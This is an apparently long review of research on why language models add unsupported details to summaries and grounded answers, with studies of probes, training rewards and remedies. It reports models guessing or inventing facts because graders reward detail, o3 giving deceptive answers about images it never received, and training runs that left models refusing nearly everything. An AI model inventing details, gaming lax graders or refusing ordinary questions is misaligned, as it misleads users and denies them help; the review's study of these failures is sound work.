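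$$\text{context score}=\cos\left(\bar{x}_{\text{attended}},\,x_n\right)\qquad \text{knowledge score}=\mathrm{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}}\,\|\,q_{\text{after}}\right)$$

The context score measures how closely the model's writing resembles the supplied text that a single attention head is attending to. It compares the direction of the current token's hidden state, *xₙ*, with that of the average hidden state of the 10% of supplied tokens to which the head gives the most weight.

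The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. The researchers converted the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after the layer, then measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A layer can score high without recalling a fact, because feed-forward layers also have other functions. Sun and colleagues call the scores intuitive proxies.

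In responses with a marked hallucination, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores on average than in faithful responses, while the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores. The heads that differed most were often ones that copy. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the relevant text, but that the model lost the information before it produced a word.

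This is a plausible explanation for the outdoor seating claim about Finch & Fork. The record contained the answer "False", and the model could have attended to it and then overridden it with a general expectation about restaurants. It can't explain the overtime claim in the same way, because the article didn't mention overtime. The second half of the finding, that the feed-forward layers contribute too much, seems more relevant to additions like this. But the study pooled additions with contradictions, so it doesn't show whether their internal patterns differ.

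It also compared whole responses from three kinds of task. Hallucinations are more common in some tasks than in others, so part of the difference in scores may reflect the task. A token-by-token comparison within summaries alone would be more convincing.

To test for causes, the researchers disturbed the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward layers while the model processed faithful responses. This changed the probabilities of the faithful text more than doing the same to other heads and layers did, so these parts matter for faithful writing, but the test doesn't show that they malfunction when a model invents something. In a more direct test, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later layers whenever a token looked suspicious. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

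A detector that combines the two scores had an AUC of 73% to 82% on *RAGTruth*, depending on the model and on whether it scored single tokens or longer chunks. Its best version beat the best competing method by only about 1.5 to 4 points, so detection works nearly as well without the theory of copying and recall.

### Additions and contradictions

An earlier study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), did separate the two kinds of error. It describes probes that read the hidden states of Llama 2 13B as it summarised news stories, took part in conversations based on a supplied fact, and described restaurants. Annotators marked the shortest passages that would have to change to make each response faithful. For example, one record gave only a restaurant's name, The Wrestlers, and its high prices, but the model added that it was by the riverside, near an Indian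 restaurant.

The probes could detect hallucinations in all three tasks, and additions tended to be easier to detect than contradictions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* found the same pattern with a different method and other models. This agreement makes it more likely that additions leave a stronger trace, and that the pattern isn't specific to one detector.

This is some evidence against the hypothesis that a model's internal state differs little between details it was given and details it invented. But the strength of the signal varied with the task and the part of the model, and the model is now very old.

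To get more examples with less work, the researchers also took faithful responses and changed the supplied text so that the responses no longer matched it. For instance, they removed an attribute from a restaurant's record but kept the description that mentioned it. They then ran these responses through the model and trained probes on its hidden states. The probes generally did poorly at detecting hallucinations that the model had produced itself.

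The researchers attribute this to the difference between artificial and natural examples. It may also matter that the model did not choose the words in the artificial ones. A person's description can mention a riverside for reasons unrelated to what the model would have written, so the model's hidden state may mostly reflect that the phrase is unexpected. In a natural embellishment, the model itself assigned the phrase a high probability. Lindsey's experiments with planted words have the same limitation.

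### Reading attention in a model without labels

Most probes work only for the model they were trained on, because different models arrange the same information differently. Bar-Shalom and colleagues illustrate this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 attention heads. They used an existing measure, based on ratios of attention weights, that falls at certain heads when a token is likely to be a hallucination. For the same token, the measure's values at heads in matching positions in the two models had a correlation of 0.04, so knowing which heads matter in one model did not help with the other.

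Their detector avoids this problem by giving the same result whatever order the heads are in. The order within a layer is arbitrary, because one can shuffle the heads and rearrange the weights that combine them without changing the model's output. The detector takes as input each token's probability and the *attention map*, a record of how much weight every head gave to every earlier token.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. On the tasks in *RAGTruth*, the best version had an average AUC of 69.4%, compared with 59.8% for token probabilities alone. A similar network that took account of the order of the heads scored 58.7%. The improvement over token probabilities ranged from 23 points for Llama 2 13B to less than one for Mistral 7B.

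The detector scores each token as the model writes it and adds about 6% to the running time, so it could stop a response as soon as an invention looks likely. But its AUC is 69%, so given an invented example and a genuine one, it would rank them the wrong way round almost a third of the time.

The result still shows that invented and faithful text differ in ways that carry over from one model to another. It is less clear that the difference depends on where a detail came from. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested the detector on questions that models had to answer from memory, and its average AUC was 67.7%, almost as high as before. Those questions came without a document, so the detector can't have been measuring whether the model used one. It may partly be detecting the model's uncertainty instead.

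## What in training teaches a model to supply details?

Both pre-training and the later training on example answers and judgements could teach a model to add details.

### Learning from finished documents

In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next in a document becomes more likely. Over a whole collection of documents, this reduces the *cross-entropy loss*:

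$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(x)]$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability the model gives to a document *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over documents. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text.

Most pre-training documents are finished work. A reporter looks up a person's age before publishing an obituary, and a doctor writes a case description with the patient's chart at hand. The finished text includes these details but not the records they came from. Pre-training therefore trains a model to predict specific details that nothing earlier in the text supplied. The documents contain few examples of a writer saying that a detail is unknown, because writers usually find the missing fact or leave it out.

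Suppose 90% of case descriptions state an age at a certain point, spread evenly over 60 possible ages. A model that matched these documents perfectly would give each age a probability of 1.5%. Sampling from those probabilities would still produce an age 90% of the time, even though the model had almost no evidence about which age it should be.

This account predicts that models will add the kinds of detail a genre usually contains, with typical values. The ages and normal temperatures in the rewritten patient accounts fit both predictions. Additions about famous subjects should often be true, like B.B. King's 15 Grammys, because the weights make the right value more likely. The tendency should also exist before assistant training, when the neurons that accompany wrong answers are already present.

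The account works less well for summaries. Careful human summaries add nothing to their source, and a model that predicts human writing well would do the same. Pre-training would encourage additions only if many human summaries contain them. Some do, since a journalist who shortens an agency report can add background from memory.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument by comparing writing with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from errors.

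Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Leaving out some correction terms, the result is

$$\text{error rate when writing}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{error rate when sorting}$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the birthday of an unfamiliar person. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model can't tell which is right, it will also write false birthdays.

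The share of such errors depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. This uses Alan Turing's idea that the proportion of things seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training.

The result assumes a *calibrated* model, one whose probabilities roughly match real frequencies. Reducing the cross-entropy loss tends to produce calibration, but later training can change it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers could avoid errors entirely by responding "I don't know" to any other question. Pre-training can therefore explain where false details come from, but not why they remain in a finished product. The theorem also does little to explain the 15 Grammys, because it concerns false statements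 and that one is true.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute the persistence of errors to the way developers grade models. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect a guess to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from guessing is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the threshold rises to 90%. With *t* = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

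Most tests use this last rule. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Such tests also give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so they reward "September 30" over "sometime in autumn" even if the model has good evidence only for the season. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

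This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't test it by training models under different scoring rules. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train towards it or use its scores to choose between versions.

Amatya and colleagues provide a more direct test with KnowRL, a training method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On those points alone, a guess with probability *p* of being correct has a higher expected score than declining only when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. Several of their training runs ended with the model refusing almost everything, and the released version declined most questions on a factual test. Credit for declining can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly. But another run with the same points, which began with training on example answers, ended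 with a refusal rate of 0.2%, so the scoring rule evidently doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

### When an extra detail pays

Kalai and colleagues mainly analyse single questions, where the model either answers or declines. A summary contains many optional details, so the incentive needs a slightly different calculation. As an illustration, suppose that each extra detail gains *g* points because the text seems more informative. If the detail is an invention, the grader notices with probability *q* and deducts *c* points. The expected gain from adding an invented detail is

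$$g-qc$$

so adding it pays when *g* is greater than *qc*. With *g* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, inventing pays if the grader catches fewer than one invention in ten. A grader who compares two summaries without reading the article will catch very few. One who checks facts online might catch the ramp agent's overtime but would approve King's 15 wins. Only a grader who checks every detail against the article gives the model a reason to leave out additions that are true.

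Even a reward designed to improve accuracy can favour extra claims. Amatya and colleagues analyse FactGRPO, a method whose main reward is *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that evidence supports. If a further claim has probability *p* of being supported, adding it raises the expected reward when

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2}>\frac{S}{T+1},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{S}{T+1}$$

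Adding a claim therefore raises an answer's expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right exceeds the current score. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 33 scores about 36%, so adding a claim that is 40% likely to be right raises its expected score, even though the claim is probably wrong.

The reward also counts supported claims that are irrelevant to the request, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one. Models trained by other methods wrote irrelevant claims too, so the reward can't be the only cause. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the reward didn't make answers more detailed. Supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9, though they ran only a tenth of the published training.

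### Longer answers and more wrong facts

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary preference training affects accuracy. They first trained Llama 2 70B on answers written by people. They then had this model write several answers to each of many requests and grade each answer on how well it followed the request. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the higher-graded answers.

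| Type of request | Correct facts per answer | Wrong facts per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| General factual requests | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| Mixed set from several sources | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

Training for preferred answers made the model write more in every case, but the share of added facts that were wrong depended on the subject. Biographies became about 22% longer, and 70% of the added facts were wrong, compared with 56% of the facts in the earlier biographies. On the mixed set, most of the added facts were correct. When the researchers ranked answers to factual requests by accuracy alone, biographies became slightly shorter and contained 23.9 wrong facts instead of 26.8.

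GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the wordier model's answers to the earlier version's 73% of the time. Lin and colleagues reported that their method, which rewards both accuracy and following the request, improved accuracy without making this judge less likely to prefer the answers. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method with some substitute components and confirmed the gain in accuracy, but their version won only 38% of comparisons with the standard model, compared with the published 51%. If that result holds, a developer who relies on such a judge will tend to choose the less accurate model.

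These graders were all language models, so the results don't show what people prefer. Older evidence suggests that details make people more likely to believe a story. In mock-trial experiments published in 1989, the psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found that trivial details in an eyewitness's testimony, such as exactly what someone had bought in a shop, could influence judgements of guilt. Listeners may take such details as a sign that the witness remembers the event well.

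That inference has some basis with a human witness, since memories of real events tend to contain more detail than imagined ones. It is a poor guide to a model's text, because a model can produce a precise number as easily as a vague phrase. People who rate chatbot answers may still apply it, and would then unintentionally reward invented details. But judging a witness in a mock trial is different from comparing two summaries, so the courtroom result makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

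### Training on facts the model did not know

The people who write example answers often know things the model doesn't. Some researchers suspected that learning from such answers teaches a model to state facts without any basis for them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each factual question many times, using ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained copies of the model on question sets with different proportions of unknown facts.

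The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts, then tested it on separate questions it had answered reliably before this training. Its accuracy was 96% when they stopped training early and 56% when they continued until it had learned the whole set. Across all mixtures of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned.

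Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar loss of about 15 percentage points in a small Qwen model, but they questioned the usual explanation. They taught models the locations of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Under the usual explanation, both kinds of name should have taught the same bad habit, because both trained the model to give an answer it had no previous basis for.

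After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by at most 4 points when they had codes. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names that mixed ordinary syllables with code, and the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the weights, so a model that learns Bergadena is in Greece may put Milan there too.

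This is convincing evidence about why models forget facts. It is weaker evidence about why they make up answers when they never knew the facts, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. A habit of answering without knowledge would show up most clearly on questions the model had not answered correctly before.

A pilot experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to testing that habit. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without a search tool. Those written with the tool were more accurate, averaging 18.6 correct and 15.9 wrong facts, compared with 14.4 and 22.0 without it. They then trained the model to prefer the more accurate biographies and had it write new ones without the tool. These averaged 12.7 correct and 34.9 wrong facts, compared with 13.5 and 23.7 for a version that had only learned from the same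 biographies as examples.

The preferred biographies contained slightly fewer facts than the others, so the model wasn't just copying their level of detail. It may have learned to write the kinds of detail that the search results had supplied, even when it had no search results. A model does something similar when it adds a blood pressure reading to a patient's account. But the experiment used one small model from 2023, and interference between similar facts could have contributed.

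### How often current models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many subjects and lets them decline to answer. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

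| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Missing knowledge can't explain these differences, because the rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Pre-training in general is also a poor explanation, since all these models learned to predict text. Developers' choices must matter, probably in later training, but the companies don't publish enough to show which ones.

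Guessing less can mean giving fewer right answers. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Combined with their hallucination rates, these figures imply that Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions and Argon to about 2%. Carbon may have learned more facts, but a model that declines less often will also get some guesses right.

The incentives have changed a little since Kalai and colleagues examined them. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its overall ranking in October, in which correct answers on this test count for 10% of the score and avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5%. A developer can therefore gain from training a model to decline to answer, and a lower hallucination rate helped Argon's position in an earlier version. But GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November despite a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, so a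 model can still rank near the top while guessing often.

The test covers factual questions without a supplied document. A model that declines to name an obscure battle might still add King's Grammys to a summary, because it is sure of them. The 12 earlier models that wrote about imaginary users differed much less in their share of unsupported claims. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but a low guessing rate is weak evidence that a model writes faithful summaries.

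### What each explanation predicts

The studies of later training all checked facts against the world, and none counted additions to a supplied text. They can show that a training method makes a model say more or guess more, but it is an inference that the method also makes the model embellish. The experiments that gave models a text to work from can help test this inference, because each explanation predicts a different pattern in the results.

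| Explanation | When additions should be most common | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Likely continuation | The genre usually contains the detail | Large differences between current models |
| Rewarded guessing or detail | Graders like detail and rarely check it | Fewer additions about users who don't fit stereotypes |
| Compliance | The request or form demands an answer | Details nobody requested, such as King's 15 wins |
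| Weak source tracking | The model knows facts closely related to the text | The large effect of a short grounding instruction |

GPT-5.5 provides the strongest evidence that models invent details to comply with a request, since it invented reactions to a post almost only when the form required them. The smaller models that invented reactions in every format need another explanation. A good candidate is that they were writing the likely continuation, since text about people's reactions normally includes what those reactions were.

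Pre-training can make a particular detail probable, and rewards in later training can then affect how readily the model writes it without support. In signal detection terms, a reward for guessing would loosen the model's criterion for stating a detail without necessarily reducing its ability to distinguish supported details from unsupported ones. That would explain why models with similar pre-training can guess at very different rates, and why an instruction can prevent many of a model's unsupported claims.

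Weak source tracking is harder to separate from likely continuation, because both predict true additions about famous people. Obscure people offer a better test. Weak source tracking predicts few additions about someone the model has never encountered, because it has no knowledge of that person to confuse with the article's contents. Likely continuation still predicts an age or a job title if articles of that kind usually give one. The invented ages in the patient accounts favour likely continuation. Most of them didn't match the original exam case, and because the patients never existed, the model can't have recalled their ages from another source.

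## What reduces embellishment, and what does it cost?

Remedies range from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. Most also remove some details that the source material supports, or make them vaguer, so a drop in unsupported claims is hard to interpret without a count of the supported details that were lost.

### Telling the model to stay within the material

The grounding instruction in Mohammadi's pilot nearly ended gap-filling on questions with no answer. It worked less well on claims added to a supported answer, such as B.B. King's 15 Grammys. By the stricter judge's count, these additions fell from 56% to 17% of the question parts that the material covered for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 41% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Where a form requires an answer, an instruction may not be enough, and the form needs a value such as "insufficient evidence".

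A more elaborate instruction can make a model's responses worse. Madiraju told Gemma 4 E2B, a very small model, to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of questions with contradictory premises, down from 30%. This was one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show that such instructions fail in general.

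Grounding instructions also give little protection when the material is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions with five passages each. In one version, no passage contained the answer. In another, used for 532 questions, Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the name of the singer Tami Lynn with "Anne Archer". The models were instructed to use only the passages and to abstain if these lacked enough information.

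The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage contained a planted answer. Most of the answers given with a planted answer present (63%) repeated the planted name, so they weren't embellishments. The passage stated that Anne Archer sang the song, so a model that repeated her name had followed the instruction.

Another 3% of the answers were correct despite the edit. The remaining answers, about a third of the total or 14% of the misleading questions, were wrong in some other way. Some of these names may have come from the other passages, but the rate is still well above 3%. A passage that looks relevant may make a model more likely to answer, even when the model doesn't use the information in it.

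*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that are true but about the wrong time, place or person. For example, a user might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 but supply only the figure for 2016. A model that answers with the 2016 figure is filling a gap, even though the number appears in the material.

Six open models answered 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say that the information was insufficient. When a model could answer a question correctly without any passage, adding a mismatched passage led it to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved this rate, mainly because they abstained far more often. The instruction also lowered their accuracy even when they had the right passage.

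Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a mismatched passage applied to the question. They correctly answered no in 62.4% of cases, but in 20.3% of those cases they still chose the wrong answer when given the same passage in the main test. This is further evidence that a model can have information about what the material supports without using it to answer.

Misleading material can still mislead larger models. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) reports that a persuasive pitch misled each of seven models, including Anthropic's recent Claude Fable 5.1, in at least 87% of 31 sales cases involving contradictions. A procedure the paper calls "grounded" recovered 81% to 90% of the cases, so the system around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

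### Checking the text before release

A developer can require the model to attach a quotation from the material to every claim, then have a program search the material for the quotation. This would catch cases like the response that introduced a premise with "The passage states:" when the premise appeared only in the question. The search can't show that a quotation supports the claim. For example, when a model listed "Thanks, Alan" as a request made in an email, the quotation would have passed because those words were in the email. A judge model could check for support, but it would also make mistakes.

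The judge in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5% of 980 supported details. A system that deleted everything the judge flagged would lose 49 supported details to remove 20 unsupported ones. Having a person review the flagged details would save many of the 49, but it would take longer.

Another approach is to let software supply the details that models tend to invent. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a system that plans changes to genomes and takes its numerical values from tools. In a test of 14 requests, it let no unsupported claims through. But a small model that used the tools completed little of the work, although it invented nothing. Explicit warnings against fabrication kept invented values to 0% for two models and 2.1% for a third, so a prompt could provide much of the same protection.

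Developers can also control what goes into the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines four fabrications by an AI agent in regular use and traces them all to bad input, such as error logs, old alerts and unsourced summaries of earlier days. The remedies included filtering out such messages and labelling how credible each source was. Such a label might have helped with GPT-5.5's note that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle" by marking it as a guess rather than something the user had said.

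Zhu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models*, found that labels describing a passage's role changed how often models adopted misleading content by 56 to 84 percentage points. Mislabeling a passage could therefore do as much harm as labeling it correctly does good.

### Withholding answers that look unsupported

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with an automatic check. The check uses three numbers between 0 and 1. *A* is how far three answers to the same question agree, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the supplied text. The system withholds an answer when

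$$1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}>0.55$$

Hintsanen tested the design on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. The check alone never blocked a correct answer to the ten answerable questions, but on 18% to 24% of all questions the models still answered when they should have abstained. The check did worst when two supplied sources conflicted. The models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, in words from the text, so all three numbers looked good.

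The instruction alone removed these errors for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but each model then missed one of the ten answerable questions. Adding the check changed neither result. For GPT-3.5, adding the check reduced the error rate from 6% to 4%. In a separate test of 100 questions without supplied text, GPT-3.5 answered 38 with the instruction alone and none with the instruction and check combined. The check therefore seems most useful for models that follow instructions poorly.

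It would probably miss King's 15 wins, because a model may add that detail every time to a summary that otherwise reuses the article's words. If *A*, *P* and *C* were all 0.9, the score would be 0.1, far below the cutoff.

Setiawan tried a different check, in which the model answered once with the passages and once from memory. If the two answers disagreed and the one from memory was confident, the system withheld both. With this check, the models answered 13.3% of misleading questions, down from 41.6%, but the system also discarded many correct answers. The check also works against the purpose of grounding, since people often supply a document because it contains information the model lacks or gets wrong.

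A less strict version used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It kept more correct answers, but it failed when the answer from memory was wrong and the misleading passage agreed with it. Neither version would catch King's 15 wins, because the article doesn't contradict them. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tests, not methods ready for use.

### Backing off to a less specific claim

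A system can sometimes make a doubtful detail vaguer instead of deleting it. Suppose a 2026 article describes a head teacher as "born in the early 1960s", and a model's summary calls her "aged 64". If the early 1960s means 1960 to 1964, she is between 61 and 66, so the summary could say "in her sixties" instead. That is less precise, but unlike the exact age, it follows from the article.

If an article about a head teacher gives no clue to her age, "in her sixties" is just as unsupported as "aged 64", though more likely to be true. Making a claim less specific until it is probably true therefore doesn't ensure that the source supports it. A summary of this article should call her "a head teacher" and leave out her age.

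In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed a version of backing off with a statistical guarantee. Their method splits an answer into claims, gives each one a confidence score and removes those that score below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, researchers need a set of *n* answers in which someone has checked every claim. For each answer, they find the lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims. They sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one at position

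$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where *α* is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 checked answers and *α* set to 10%, this is the 90th cutoff. If new answers come from the same kinds of request as the checked ones, at least 90% of them should, on average, contain no false claim after the removals.

This technique is called *conformal prediction*. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor. But poor scores raise the cutoff, so the method also removes many true claims, and the guarantee would still hold if it removed every claim.

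Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee concerns false claims. To use their method against embellishment, researchers would have to label each claim by whether the supplied material supports it, and they would need a score that measures support. A model's confidence would be a bad score, because a cutoff high enough to remove King's 15 wins would probably also remove most of the summary.

### Rewarding supported claims

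In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An obvious score is *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports.

Rewarding precision alone favours short or vague answers. Suppose a model can state ten facts about someone with 95% reliability and another 20 with 60% reliability. If it writes only the first ten, its expected precision is 95%. If it writes all 30, expected precision falls to about 72%, but the answer gains 12 correct facts on average. The model could raise its precision above 95% by stating only one fact it is sure of, or by replacing details such as "aged 64" with "an adult".

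Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to counter this:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B$$

Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that web search results support. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much the judge's preference counts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of factual requests.

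| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

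The model trained for precision alone didn't lose detail here, but its answers became less relevant. Detail may have survived partly because the score divided the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one, so nine correct claims out of nine scored 0.9 but one out of one scored only 0.5. As an example of lost relevance, a model in an early experiment was asked about Leon Wildes, said he was an immigration attorney, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A simpler method, training the model on its own most accurate answers, did reduce detail, from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5.

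The last two rows show that a high weight on detail added 15 supported claims per answer, but also six unsupported ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines a checklist of facts, prepared before training, with a penalty for excessive length.

### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. An answer scores 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being free of errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. This reward therefore also pushes the model towards short answers.

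To limit this, the training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\text{objective}=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{original model})$$

The first term is the average reward, and *D*ₖₗ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. When the weight β was too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable weight, the number of claims in biographies by Qwen3 8B fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A judge model rated the answers to general requests about as highly as before, at 53.9% compared with 54.7%. When the reward was the share of supported claims, that score fell to 42.2%, and the answers tended to become more superficial.

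They also tried rewarding answers only for quality, as scored by a judge model. The share of wrong claims in long answers then rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The judge is the kind of grader described in the previous section, one that rewards detail and rarely catches invented details.

The all-or-nothing reward is also limited, because the judge checks only for contradictions. No published account contradicts the claim that the ramp agent had been working overtime, so the model could add it without lowering its reward.

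### What "I don't know" should be worth

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used questions with short answers and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Guessing then gets a higher average reward than declining when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. They also tried other rewards for declining. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

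| Score for declining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Scoring "I don't know" as 0 instead of −1 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than four points. Raising the score to 0.5 was a worse tradeoff because right answers fell by another six points, while wrong answers fell by less than four. In every row, the model still gave more right answers than before training, so training did more than make it cautious.

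On questions so hard that almost no method could answer them, the model trained with a score of 0 for declining declined 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrong. The version trained with a score of −1 for declining got nearly all of them wrong. Several KnowRL runs also gave credit for declining and ended with a model that refused almost everything, so the best score for declining may depend on the method and the model.

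### Questions about deleted images

During training, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 system, for admitting when it couldn't do what the user had asked. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI created these situations by removing important content from users' requests, disabling tools or making them return errors, and setting coding tasks that nobody could complete.

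In one test, OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The earlier model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI uses "deceptive" for answers that misrepresent a model's reasoning or actions. An answer about a chart the model never received is also a clear case of gap-filling.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
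|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers on impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The last row comes from AbstentionBench, a broader test in which some questions leave out information or have no answer. The model improved by only nine points there, whereas the tests with large improvements closely resembled the training tasks. The training may have taught the model to recognise particular kinds of missing input more than to notice gaps in general.

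OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* suggests that reducing embellishment can also reduce the number of correct claims. On requests typical of ChatGPT's users, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's, while correct claims per response fell from 7.7 to 7.2. Between GPT-4o and its faster successor, gpt-5-main, the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, and correct claims per response fell from 6.8 to 5.9. Successive models differ in many ways, so training against invention may not fully explain either change.

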